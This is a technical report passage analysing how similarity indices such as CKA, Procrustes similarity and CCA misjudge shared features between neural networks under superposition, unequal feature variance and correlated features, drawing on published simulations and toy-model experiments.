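Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, study how CKA between two brain regions changes when electrodes record only some of the neurons. They find that the expected score is approximately the true CKA multiplied by a factor for each region. Each factor depends on the number of recorded neurons and the representation's dimensionality, but not on how similar the regions are. A toy network with a Gaussian encoder fits their model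 if we treat its neurons as a random sample of all possible weighted sums of its features. The true CKA is then u, the dimensionality is l, and their general formula reduces to the one above.

### Pairs that share less and score more

The table applies the formula to pairs of equal width in which each network stores 1,000 features.

| Overlap u | m = 100 | m = 300 | m = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.115 | 0.237 |
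| 0.75 | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.355 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.231 | 0.473 |

Two 900-neuron networks that share half their features score 0.237, which is higher than the 0.231 for two 300-neuron networks that share all their features. This reversed ranking may not be caused by lost information. With eight features active at a time, the nominal threshold for recovering the features is about 39 neurons, and even the 100-neuron networks are well above it.

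The nine pairs allow 27 comparisons between different overlaps. CKA correctly orders all nine comparisons between pairs of the same width but only nine of the 18 across widths, for a total of 18 out of 27. The wider pair scores higher in every comparison across widths, so CKA is right there only when the wider pair also shares more. The total depends on the widths chosen, because tripling the width here changes the score more than doubling the overlap does. CKA would get more comparisons right if the widths were closer together.

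The formula also shows how much wider a pair of networks with less overlap must be to reach the same similarity score. Under heavy compression, doubling both widths roughly compensates for halving the overlap. A half-overlapping pair needs about 222 neurons per network to match a fully overlapping pair with 100. The required increase is proportionally larger when compression is weaker, and matching a fully overlapping pair with 300 neurons per network takes about 857. If the fully overlapping networks have more than about 334 neurons each, no half-overlapping pair that is still in superposition can match their score.

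Comparing only networks of the same width works in the table because every network there stores 1,000 features, but networks of the same width can store different numbers of features. Two 300-neuron networks that each store 300 features, half of them shared, would score 0.25, which is higher than the 0.231 for two 300-neuron networks with 1,000 identical features. The researcher would have to match the ratio of neurons to features, and nobody knows that ratio for a real network.

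### The published simulation

Liu and colleagues simulate pairs of networks with 1,000 features per network, overlaps from 0.7 to 1, and 8,192 inputs. They generate sparse feature values as in the full-overlap simulation, with about k of each network's features active on average, for k = 50, 100, 150 and 200. The first network's width stays at three times the nominal recovery threshold, k ln(l/k), while the second's varies from one to three times the threshold. The reference score is the CKA of a fully overlapping pair whose second network has a width equal to the threshold. Some pairs with less overlap but a wider second network score higher.

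The formula produces the same inversion. At k = 100, the threshold is about 230 neurons and the first network has 691. The formula predicts a score of about 0.28 when the second network has 230 neurons and shares all its features with the first, and about 0.29 when the second network has 691 neurons and shares only 70% of them.

The margin is small partly because only one network's width changes. Tripling one width raises the score by at most a factor of √3, so in this design a pair that shares less than 58% of its features cannot outscore a fully overlapping one. At the four sparsity levels in the simulation, the minimum overlap for an inversion, calculated from the formula, is 65%, 68%, 69% and 70%. The published range of overlaps therefore starts almost exactly where inversions become possible. Varying both widths, as in the table above, allows much larger inversions.

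The narrow network at the threshold may also not store all its features, because the true recovery threshold may differ from k ln(l/k) by a constant factor. If some features are unrecoverable at 230 neurons, the fully overlapping pair doesn't share everything, and its low score is partly correct. The pair with 70% overlap is especially sensitive to this. According to the formula, a fully overlapping pair scores higher than it once the second network has about 250 neurons, so a true threshold only 9% higher would remove this inversion. The inversions at higher overlaps would survive a much larger error in the threshold. The corresponding width is about 354 neurons for the pair with 80% overlap and about 495 for the pair with 90% overlap, which is more than twice the nominal threshold.

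The limited number of inputs has a smaller effect. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that, in a finite sample, the covariances between the neurons of two unrelated networks average zero, but their squares add up to a positive number on average. The standard CKA formula therefore gives unrelated networks a positive score that grows with width divided by the number of inputs. With 8,192 inputs, two disjoint networks of 691 neurons would score about 0.05. Including this effect raises the two predictions at k = 100 from 0.28 and 0.29 to about 0.30 and 0.32, which roughly doubles the gap between them, but the inversion exists without it.

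Adding neurons raises CKA both by reducing the compression of features and by increasing the score that networks get by chance. Using more inputs, or an estimator that corrects for the number of inputs, removes only the chance component. Chun and colleagues point out that the usual corrected estimator averages zero for two unrelated random matrices of any width, but its score still depends on the number of neurons when the true similarity isn't zero.

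### Procrustes similarity and CCA grow with the square root

When each feature has its own neuron, linear CKA, Procrustes similarity and the mean canonical correlation all equal u for networks with equally many features. Under heavy compression, CKA remains proportional to u, but the other two do not. For independent Gaussian encoders of equal width, with many more shared features than neurons, both are approximately

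0.85 · √(u · m/l).

This calculation is also the report's own. It uses the same random-matrix approximation as the case of identical lists, and no published simulation supports it. Part of the mathematics is standard. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) gives the distribution of the canonical correlations at full overlap, and *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) gives their mean square for large matrices.

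The square root arises because Procrustes similarity and CCA add up a limited number of singular values. Without compression, each shared feature has its own singular value, so each additional shared feature adds a term to the sum. A compressed network has only m singular values, and every shared feature contributes to all of them. These contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so doubling the number of shared features multiplies each singular value by about √2. This doubles the squared singular values, which CKA adds up instead.

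The next table shows the scores for two networks with 100 neurons and 1,000 features each. It includes regression R² because, like CKA, R² is proportional to overlap. The expected value of R² is u·m/l, where m is the width of the network used as the predictor.

| Index | u = 0.25 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| Regression R² | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
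| Mean canonical correlation | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The same score can therefore correspond to very different overlaps. At this width, networks with a CKA of 0.09 share every feature, while networks with a Procrustes similarity of 0.09 share fewer than 15% of them. Differences between scores are also easy to misread. A pair of networks with a Procrustes similarity of 0.19 scores about 30% lower than a pair with 0.27, but shares only half as many features.

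In *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) compare CKA and Procrustes similarity without assuming anything about features. They show that the natural counterpart of CKA is the square of Procrustes similarity, which is proportional to u under heavy compression. They also find that the two indices can differ by a factor of two or three, and they derive loose bounds on one given the other. For two networks of 100 neurons with a CKA of 0.09, the bounds allow a Procrustes similarity anywhere from 0.03 to 1.

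Taking a square root doesn't change the order of the scores, so Procrustes similarity and CCA have the same ranking problem as CKA. At equal widths and under heavy compression, all the indices in the table depend only on the product of the overlap u and the ratio m/l. A half-overlapping pair with three times the width of a fully overlapping pair scores higher on every index. A researcher who checked a CKA ranking against Procrustes and regression could find that all three gave the same wrong ranking.

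### Working back from a score to an overlap

Inverting the formula would be easy if CKA depended on only one unknown. The researcher knows the number of neurons but not the number of features or the overlap, and many combinations of the two give the same score. Suppose two 300-neuron networks have a CKA of 0.20. Each network could store 1,200 features and share all of them with the other. Each could also store 600 and share 60%, or store 300 and share 40%. The number of shared features is 1,200 in the first case, 360 in the second and 120 in the third. (If features also differ in variance, even more combinations fit the same score.)

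The CKA score sets a minimum for the feature overlap. For networks in superposition with independent Gaussian encoders, the compression factors multiply to less than one half, so the overlap must be more than twice the score. A CKA of 0.20 therefore means the overlap is above 0.40, but it could be anything from there up to 1. On these assumptions, a high score is good evidence that networks share features, but a low score is weak evidence either way.

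A researcher who knows the feature counts can calculate the overlap by dividing the score by the two compression factors. The counts are known in a toy model but must be estimated in a real network, and different methods count different things. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, for instance, estimates the number of effective features from the entropy of sparse-autoencoder activations. If most of a network's 1,000 interpretable features are rarely active, it may have only 50 effective ones. For two 100-neuron networks, using a count of 50 instead of 1,000 would raise the combined compression factor from 0.09 to 0.66 and make the estimated overlap about seven times smaller.

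Chun and colleagues avoid the need for a count by changing how CKA is estimated. The denominator of CKA contains the squared covariances between all pairs of neurons within each network, including each neuron paired with itself. In the toy model, the squared covariance averages l for two different neurons of the same network and is about l² for a neuron paired with itself. When the network is heavily compressed, these self-pairings make up most of the denominator. Their estimator leaves them out and averages over the remaining pairs. The squared covariance between neurons of different networks averages s, so the corrected score is s divided by l, which is the overlap u.

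For two synthetic populations with identical features and Gaussian weights, where the true CKA is 1, the corrected CKA stays close to 1 even with few neurons, while the ordinary CKA can become arbitrarily small. The result is similar for two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of one monkey, where the true CKA should also be 1. Both comparisons test full overlap. Between two monkeys, the corrected CKA for the same region is about 0.6 in the primary visual cortex and 0.3 in the inferior temporal cortex, but the true values are unknown.

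Kang and colleagues also estimate the full population's similarity from a limited sample of neurons, but they assume that the variances of the population's principal components follow a power law. They fit the rate of decay to the recorded data, then calculate how much the sampling has mixed the components. The power law is a reasonable assumption for the visual cortex recordings they study, but it doesn't describe a toy model in which every feature has the same variance, so using their method there would require a different assumption.

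Dividing by the compression factors and leaving out the self-pairings both require independent encoders. Leaving out the self-pairings also requires each network's neurons to behave like random draws. The opposite pairs that toy models learn break this requirement, because with one pair per neuron, different neurons in the same network have zero covariance, which makes the corrected denominator zero. The same happens for any encoder that spreads its features evenly enough to give every direction in activation space the same variance. If two such encoders are independent, CKA is about u·m/l, and dividing by the Gaussian factors at m = 300 would overestimate the overlap by 30%.

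Related encoders cause larger errors. Suppose two 100-neuron networks each store 1,000 features, share half of them, and use the same direction for every shared feature. The same kind of calculation as before gives a CKA of about 0.27. This is below the overlap of 0.5 because each network's shared features also interfere with features that the other network lacks. But it is three times the score of two networks of the same width that share all 1,000 features through independent encoders. Rank inversions can therefore occur even among networks with the same width and number of features, if some pairs have more closely related encoders than others.

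Correcting the score of 0.27 for compression, by either method, would give an overlap of about 3. This is impossible, so the researcher would know that an assumption had failed. A weaker relationship between the encoders is harder to notice. If the entries for the shared features had a correlation of only 0.4 across the two encoders, the corrected overlap would be about 0.90 instead of 0.5, but it would still look plausible.

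## High-variance and correlated features: theory and trained networks

So far, all planted features have been uncorrelated and had the same variance. In real data, some words and objects are far more common than others, and many tend to occur together. Unequal variances and correlations can each move a similarity score far from the feature overlap u even without superposition, so the examples below use networks with one neuron per feature.

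A feature's variance in the activations is the variance of its value multiplied by the squared length of its direction. A feature can therefore dominate a layer's variance either because its value varies widely in the data or because the network amplifies it.

### One strong feature and ninety-nine weak ones

Suppose a network has 100 neurons and stores 100 uncorrelated features. One strong feature has a variance of 100, and the 99 weak features have a variance of 1 each. Two such networks have an overlap u of 0.01 if they share only the strong feature, and 0.99 if they share all the weak features but each has its own strong one.

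With one neuron per feature, XᵀX is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is a feature's variance multiplied by the number of inputs. XᵀY has the same entries for the shared features and zeros for the rest. Linear CKA squares these entries before adding them. The squares of one network's variances add up to 100² + 99 = 10,099, and the strong feature accounts for 10,000 of that. Two networks therefore have a CKA of 10,000/10,099, or 0.990, if they share only the strong feature, and 99/10,099, or 0.0098, if they share only the weak ones.

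Procrustes similarity adds the variances without squaring them. The weak features have a combined variance of 99, almost the same as the strong feature's 100, so the two cases get nearly equal scores of 99/199 and 100/199. The variances don't affect CCA because it rescales every direction to the same variance before comparing the networks.

Each score in the table is a weighted overlap, the total weight of the shared features divided by the total weight of all features in one network. The indices differ only in how a feature's weight depends on its variance v.

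| Index | Weight of a feature | Only the strong feature shared (u = 0.01) | Only the weak features shared (u = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | v² | 0.990 | 0.0098 |
| Procrustes similarity | v | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| Regression R² | v | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | √v | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

(The values for projection-weighted CCA assume that each canonical variable is a single feature.)

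Linear CKA ranks the two cases in the wrong order by a very large margin, and Procrustes similarity hardly distinguishes them. Variances well below 100 can also distort CKA. At a variance of about 10, or a standard deviation just over three times that of the others, a feature counts as much as the other 99 combined. Compression wouldn't remove this distortion, since two networks with 50 neurons and independent random encoders would still have a CKA of about 0.93 if they shared only the feature with variance 100.

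SVCCA gives nearly the same scores as CCA here because its 99% variance cutoff removes at most one weak direction. But if the strong feature's variance were 10,000, the 99 weak features would together hold just under 1% of the total variance, and the cutoff would remove all of them. SVCCA would then return 1 for networks that share only the strong feature and 0 for networks that share only the weak ones.

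Unequal feature frequencies are less artificial than a single dominant feature and have a similar effect. If a feature is usually zero, its variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a feature that is active on 10% of inputs has about nine times the variance of one that is active on 1%. Suppose the frequencies of 100 features follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, so that the nth most common feature is 1/n as common as the first. Two networks that share only their ten most common features would have a CKA of about 0.95, a Procrustes similarity of 0.56 and a mean canonical correlation of 0.10. If they shared only the other 90 features, the scores would be 0.05, 0.44 and 0.90.

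### Evidence from neural recordings

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive the same weights without assuming anything about features. They take a set of activations, replace one principal component with random noise of equal variance, and compare the result with the original. If the principal components have variances λᵢ and the noise replaces component k, then

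CKA ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ² and Procrustes similarity ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ.

The approximation requires enough inputs for the noise to be nearly uncorrelated with the other components. The formulas closely match the scores that Cloos and colleagues measured on recordings from five experiments with nonhuman primates. (They call Procrustes similarity normalized Bures similarity, but the formula is the same.) In the network with one strong feature, replacing a weak feature lowers CKA by 0.0001 and Procrustes similarity by 0.005. Both drops are small, but the second is fifty times as large.

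In another experiment, Cloos and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it by gradient ascent until its similarity to a brain recording is close to 1. The recording's weaker components appear in the synthetic data fairly early when they maximise Procrustes similarity, but only once the score is already very high when they maximise CKA. The order is nearly the same if they replace the recording with random Gaussian data that have the same variances, so it doesn't seem to depend on anything else about the brain. They acknowledge that the order may partly reflect the optimisation method.

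That worry applies less to their decoding result. In one experiment, monkeys attended to either the color or the motion of a field of dots while electrodes recorded from the frontal eye field, a region involved in directing gaze. The synthetic data reached a CKA near 1 with this recording, but a linear decoder recovered the attended property less accurately from the synthetic data than from the recording. Regardless of how the optimiser reached that score, the result shows that CKA can be almost perfect while a variable that matters for the task is poorly represented.

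It also makes any general threshold for a "good" score doubtful. The Procrustes similarity at which the synthetic data represented the task variable about as well as the recording was roughly 0.71 for a recording from the prefrontal cortex and 0.95 for the one from the frontal eye field. (These are conversions from a rescaled version of the index, on which the values were 0.5 and 0.8.)

Giving weak directions little weight can be reasonable because they are often noise. If the 99 weak neurons in each network carried random fluctuations instead of features, both networks would store the same single feature, so CKA's 0.990 would be about right and CCA's 0.01 would be badly wrong. But the covariances are the same in both cases, and all the indices in the table depend only on covariances, so none of them can be right in both. Determining whether a weak direction matters requires other evidence,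 such as whether changing the activity along it changes the network's output.

### Does a high CKA imply a high Procrustes similarity?

Cloos and colleagues also optimise two indices at once to find which combinations of scores are possible for the frontal eye field recording. When Procrustes similarity is high, CKA must also be high, but a high CKA can occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. For example, the networks that share only the strong feature have a CKA of 0.990 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.503.

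Yamins and Nayebi prove a theorem that appears to contradict this. They show that when linear CKA is near 1, a rotation and a uniform rescaling can turn one network's activations into a close match for the other's. So high CKA does imply high Procrustes similarity, but the theorem's error bound depends on the number of dimensions. The total squared error, averaged over inputs, is at most

√r · ‖K‖ · √(2(1 − CKA)).

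Here K is the second network's centered input-by-input inner-product matrix divided by the number of inputs, and r is the rank of the difference between K and the first network's matrix rescaled to the norm of K. r is at most the total number of neurons in the two networks.

The strong feature cancels in that difference, leaving 99 weak features from each network, so r is 198. ‖K‖ is about 100.5, and the bound is 198. Each network has a total variance of only 199, so the theorem permits an almost complete mismatch. The actual error is also 198, so the bound is tight for this example.

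The theorem gives a useful bound only when CKA is extremely close to 1. For networks with these variances, a CKA of 0.999 guarantees a Procrustes similarity of at least about 0.84, and a CKA of 0.9999 guarantees at least about 0.95. With fewer dimensions, the same CKA would guarantee a higher Procrustes similarity. The experiment is therefore consistent with the theorem, but a researcher who reads 0.99 as "near 1" could easily misapply the theorem.

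### Duplicated and rescaled features

Unequal variance can also make two networks look different when they store the same features. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has M neurons that all respond to feature 1 and a single neuron that responds to feature 2, and the other has the reverse. In each network, the next layer divides its weights among the copies, so both networks compute the same function. An invertible linear map also turns either set of activations into the other.

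Having M copies of a neuron multiplies the variance along its feature's direction by M. The networks' variances are therefore M and 1 in one case and 1 and M in the other, which gives

CKA = 2M / (M² + 1).

The CKA score is 0.80 with two copies, 0.20 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred, and it approaches zero as M grows. Procrustes similarity falls more slowly, as 2√M/(M + 1), and reaches 0.20 at a hundred copies. Regression gives 1 for every M, and so does CCA if the average covers only the two dimensions that the activations occupy, not all M + 1 neurons.

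Rescaling a ReLU neuron can replace copying it. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and offset by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies the variance of the neuron's activations by 100. If two networks store the same 100 features at equal variance and each then amplifies a different one this way, the overlap u is 1, but CKA drops to 0.03 and Procrustes similarity to 0.59.

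These constructions show what is possible, but not what training usually produces. Kornblith and colleagues argued that scale is fairly consistent across trained networks. If so, two networks would tend to amplify the same features. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports an experiment that inserts a linear layer into a trained image classifier. The layer initially changes nothing, and is then trained to keep the network accurate while lowering the CKA between its input and output. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no loss of accuracy. When different networks were joined by a layer trained only for accuracy, the average CKA was about 0.92 and 0.88 for the two architectures tested. However, the experiment explicitly rewarded a low CKA, which ordinary training does not.

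Symmetry in the inputs is a more natural cause. It allows many different representations to serve the same function, and these can have different tables of similarities between inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, find that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, or a penalty on activity, can make a network drift from one such representation to another, which changes its similarity table. They also find this in networks trained to encode images, where the symmetry is not obvious from the data.

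Yamins and Nayebi propose a correction that merges copies of a neuron and gives each distinct neuron the same weight. Under the conditions of their theorems, networks that match up to a linear map have a corrected CKA of 1. Weighting by neuron makes sense for networks with little spare capacity. In superposition, each neuron responds to many features, so weighting neurons equally wouldn't weight the features equally.

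### Correlated features

Correlations can produce a high score for networks with no features in common. Suppose two networks each have 100 neurons and store 100 features of variance 1, with no feature in both. Any two of the 200 features have a correlation of 0.2, which could happen if they all depend slightly on a common cause. In a set of photographs, for example, the amount of daylight might affect all 200 properties that the two networks detect.

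The number of inputs cancels, so we leave it out. Every entry of XᵀY is then 0.2, and the squares of its 10,000 entries add up to 400. XᵀX has ones on its diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, so its squared entries add up to 100 + 9,900 × 0.04 = 496, and YᵀY gives the same total. CKA is therefore 400/496, or 0.81, for networks with zero overlap.

Procrustes similarity is much lower. XᵀY has only one nonzero singular value, 20, and dividing it by 100, the total variance of each network, gives 0.20. CCA finds one correlation of 0.96, between the summed activities of the two networks, and 99 correlations of zero, so the mean is about 0.01.

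A weak correlation has such a large effect on CKA because the effects of the common cause add up across neurons. They create one direction in each network with a variance of 20.8, while every other direction has a variance of 0.8. Squaring the variances then makes this one direction dominate, just as the strong feature did. With l features per network and a correlation of c between every two of them,

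CKA = lc² / (1 + (l − 1)c²).

A feature correlation of only 0.1 gives a CKA of 0.50 with 100 features per network and 0.91 with 1,000. Procrustes similarity equals the correlation regardless of the number of features.

Both networks carry information about the daylight, and either one's summed activity predicts the other's almost perfectly. Even if we counted the daylight as an additional feature, each network would have 101 features with only one in common, an overlap of about 0.01. The CKA of 0.81 is good evidence that the networks depend on a common cause but very poor evidence about how many features they share.

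On a fixed dataset, CKA can still rank pairs of networks correctly. If the networks in this example share a fraction u of their features and all correlations between different features stay at 0.2, CKA is about 0.81 + 0.19u and Procrustes similarity is 0.2 + 0.8u. Both increase with overlap, although CKA only ranges from about 0.81 to 1. Comparisons across datasets are less reliable. Two networks that share 80% of their features have a CKA of 0.80 on data where all features are uncorrelated, slightly below the 0.81 for the disjoint networks here.

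The same problem affects comparisons between networks and brains. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) shows that two systems can easily obtain a high RSA score even though they classify objects differently. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović and colleagues) traces such scores to confounds in the stimuli, which are properties that vary together across the images. If objects with similar shapes also have similar textures, a system that responds only to shape and one that responds only to texture will represent the same pairs of images as similar. In one of their studies, networks that relied on confounds matched the monkey inferior temporal cortex as well as networks trained on natural images did.

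They recommend testing systems on images manipulated for a theoretical reason, for instance to separate shape from texture. In the example with 100 features per network, removing the correlations from the data would lower CKA from 0.81 to 0. An experimenter who plants the features can always do this. With photographs, researchers have to suspect a confound before they can remove it, and a high score gives them no reason to suspect one.

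### Trained networks with easy and hard features

The examples so far impose unequal variance on the networks. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that training can produce unequal variance even when the features are independent, equally common and equally important for the task.

In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network receives 32 binary inputs and is trained to output two planted features. The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is the sum of four other inputs modulo 2, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. The remaining 27 inputs are irrelevant. After training, the network outputs both features perfectly on inputs outside its training set.

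Lampinen and colleagues examine the last layer before the output, where the network needs both features for the same purpose, a simple linear classification. They measure how strongly the layer represents each feature by predicting the layer's activations from the feature's value and calculating the share of variance explained. *Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. An index that weights features by variance would count the easy feature about ten times as heavily as the hard one, and an index that squares the variance, as CKA does, about a hundred times as heavily.

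The hard feature affects the network's output despite its small variance. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction associated with it and could reverse the network's answer for that feature on every input, without changing its answer for the easy one. This took a smaller shift than reversing the answer for the easy feature. Covariances alone can't provide this kind of evidence, which here favors counting the weak direction as a full feature.

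#### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. A linear decoder can recover the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network, so the network has little to learn about it. Surprisingly, the variance associated with the easy feature keeps growing long after the network has learned it, particularly while performance on the hard feature is improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap shrank but didn't close.

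The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. It can determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. It can also detect each input appearing without the other and combine the two results. These methods leave different patterns in the activations, and measuring only the final answer misses some of that activity. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs. With this measure, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but otherwise remained large.

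A feature's frequency also affects how much variance it explains. In a version with two easy and two hard features, the network learned all four perfectly, but those present on 10% of inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features present on 50%. The effect is in the same direction as in the calculation with Zipf's law.

Easy features don't always dominate. In image classifiers without residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past it unchanged), color took up the most variance. In residual networks shape did, although both learned color faster. In the small networks with binary inputs, combining moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) with the Adam optimiser gave the hard feature a slight advantage by the end of training. So it would be hard to predict which features will dominate a new network, and any correction that assumed the easy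 ones do would sometimes make things worse.

#### A rank inversion in trained networks

To see how this affects similarity scores, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features, ranging from easy to hard, with five random starts for each pair. They compared the networks using RSA with Euclidean distances between activations. Two networks that both computed sum-modulo-2 features scored as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features, although a score that tracked the features would be highest for networks trained on the same pair. RSA with cosine distances gave qualitatively similar results.

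If we count only the features that the networks learned to report, the two hard-feature networks have an overlap of 1 with each other and 0 with an easy-feature network. RSA ranks these pairs in the opposite order. The problem is not unique to RSA, since CKA gave similar results in *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), which first compared easy and hard features in this way.

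In their follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues illustrate another version of the problem by comparing a network that outputs one easy and one hard feature with networks that output only one of the two. The two-feature network shares one feature with each of the others, so the overlap is 0.71 in both comparisons. Yet the two-feature network looks very similar to the network with the easy feature and very different from the one with the hard feature.

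They also point out a consequence for neuroscience. Researchers often measure how well one individual's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as a ceiling on how well any model could be expected to do. A network trained on several easy features matches networks trained on several hard features better than those networks match one another. By this standard, the network with easy features would exceed the ceiling, although it can't perform any of the hard tasks.

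The reversal is less clear-cut if one counts everything the networks store, not only what they output. A network has to use the individual inputs to calculate their sum, and in the follow-up the easy features came from the same inputs as the hard ones. If traces of these inputs remain in the last layer, a hard-feature network does share features with an easy-feature one. And because there are several ways to calculate the sum, two hard-feature networks may share fewer intermediate features than their identical outputs suggest. Lampinen and colleagues ask whether "bias" is the right word for something that reflects real differences in computation.

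These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the intermediate features were not planted and nobody has a full list of them. The calculation with one strong feature shows that unequal variance would be enough to reverse a ranking, and a tenfold gap in variance is certainly large enough to matter, but variance may not have caused the whole reversal. A cleaner test would plant every feature the layer stores and change only how strongly the network represents each one.

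Lampinen and colleagues also did not build these networks to be in superposition. The simplest ones output only two features, and the design doesn't force any of them to store more features than they have neurons. Changing the networks' width had little effect on the variance gap, but making them deeper increased it. Unequal variance is therefore a separate problem from compression, and choosing networks with the same ratio of neurons to features wouldn't remove it.

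Separating the features with sparse autoencoders before comparing them might not remove it either. Lampinen and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder is trained to reduce the squared error when reconstructing the activations, and capturing a strong feature reduces that error more than capturing a weak one. A sparse autoencoder applied to their network could therefore reconstruct most of the activity and still miss the hard feature.

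## Experiments: toy models trained in superposition

In the theory, the lowest scores come from pairs of unrelated encoders. Training might make two encoders more alike, since both networks have the same task and data. If it does, the indices would track shared features better than the random-encoder formulas suggest.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla tested similarity indices on pairs of small autoencoders in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Their data contain 64 planted features, each active on 10% of inputs with a value between 0 and 1. The features' importance in the training loss falls from 1 for the first to about 0.11 for the last. The two networks in a pair have the same width (8, 16 or 32 neurons) and differ only in their random starting weights.

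The networks resemble those of Elhage and colleagues, except that the ReLU acts on the middle-layer neurons instead of the output, so the reconstruction is Aᵀ ReLU(Az) + b. A single neuron can no longer store two features as an opposite pair, because it outputs zero whenever only the feature with the negative weight is active.

### Different seeds, different arrangements

Longon and colleagues first identify which features both networks store. For each feature, they multiply the lengths of its columns in the two encoder matrices and count the feature as shared if the product is at least 1. They admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A feature with a length of 0.95 in both networks would fail, while one with lengths of 1.3 and 0.8 would pass. The number of shared features rises with network width, and the two 32-neuron networks share nearly all 64 features.

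Column length is a less reliable guide to reconstruction here than in the original toy model. If a feature has a weight of 0.7 on one neuron and −0.7 on another, its column has a length of about 1. But when the feature is active alone, the ReLU sets the second neuron to zero, and the network reconstructs the feature at only half its value. The final layer is also linear, so 32 neurons can reproduce at most half the total variance of 64 uncorrelated features with equal variance. A better decoder might recover more from the same neurons.

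To compare how two networks arrange the shared features, Longon and colleagues match each neuron in one network to the neuron in the other whose weights on those features correlate most strongly with its own. Several neurons may have the same match. Almost all the best correlations are below 0.5, so the two networks spread the same features over their neurons in different ways.

This rules out near-copies, but it doesn't show that the arrangements are as unrelated as random ones. If two 32-neuron networks had random weights on 64 shared features, each neuron's best match would have a correlation of about 0.26. The published bound is 0.5, so the trained encoders could still be moderately related.

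### Why mixed neurons match badly

Longon and colleagues explain the effect of mixing with a short calculation. Suppose the first network has one neuron per feature, and a neuron in the second responds equally to n features. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mixed neuron's response, rescaled to variance 1, is

(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / √n.

A neuron that mixes n features has a correlation of 1/√n with each of them, so its correlation with a neuron that represents only one of those features is 0.58 when n is three and 0.32 when n is ten.

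Two networks can also mix the same number of features per neuron and still match badly. In another of their examples, one network groups the features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. Each neuron's best partner shares one of its two features, which gives a correlation of 0.5. In general, two neurons that each mix n features equally and share j of them correlate at j/n. With 64 features in 16 neurons, four to a neuron, partners that share one feature would correlate at only 0.25.

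These calculations concern mixing, which a rotation can produce without compression. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two single-feature neurons rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated neurons have a matching score of 0.71 with the originals, while linear CKA between the two versions is 1. So a low matching score alone is not evidence of low CKA. Rotation is unlikely to explain the mismatch in the trained networks, because their ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the middle layer would change what the networks compute.

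Longon and colleagues also prove that the matching score can return to 1 when it compares features recovered from each network. This holds if both encoders preserve distances between sparse inputs well enough and an exact sparse decoder recovers the features. The two sets of recovered features are then identical up to their order and sign. The proof doesn't cover sparse autoencoders, which estimate all the features in a single pass and have no guarantee of exact recovery.

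### Scores on recovered latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a network's activations from a larger set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active on any input. Longon and colleagues trained a separate TopK SAE on each toy network, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Each SAE had 64 latents, one for each planted feature. They trained the SAEs on 80% of the inputs and compared the networks on the other 20%, after deleting latents that never became active.

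At every width, the latents on average correlate better with the planted features than the neurons do. The advantage grows with width, partly because wider networks store more features and an SAE cannot recover a feature that the network did not store.

Soft matching gives a much higher score for latents than for neurons in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. At 32 neurons, where both networks store nearly all the features, the score for latents approaches 1. Longon and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to SAE reconstruction errors and to limits on what SAEs can separate. In the 8-neuron networks, the score is lower for latents than for neurons.

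As a control, they replace one network's trained SAE with an SAE that has the same design but random weights, and match its latents with the other network's trained ones. This tests whether having more units with sparser activity is enough to raise the score. It doesn't test whether trained latents would get a suitably low score for two networks with few features in common. That would require pairs of networks trained to store different features.

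Longon and colleagues suspect that the score drops at 8 neurons because the two networks share few features. If so, the low score for latents is more accurate than the higher one for neurons. But poor recovery of the features by the SAE could also cause the drop. With 64 features and an average of 6.4 active at once, the nominal recovery threshold, k ln(n/k), is about 15 neurons. The SAE improves matching at the two widths above this threshold and worsens it at the one below. But the threshold falls to 8 neurons if the network stores only about 35 of the features, and the 8-neuron networks may well store fewer. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary overlap and width separately.

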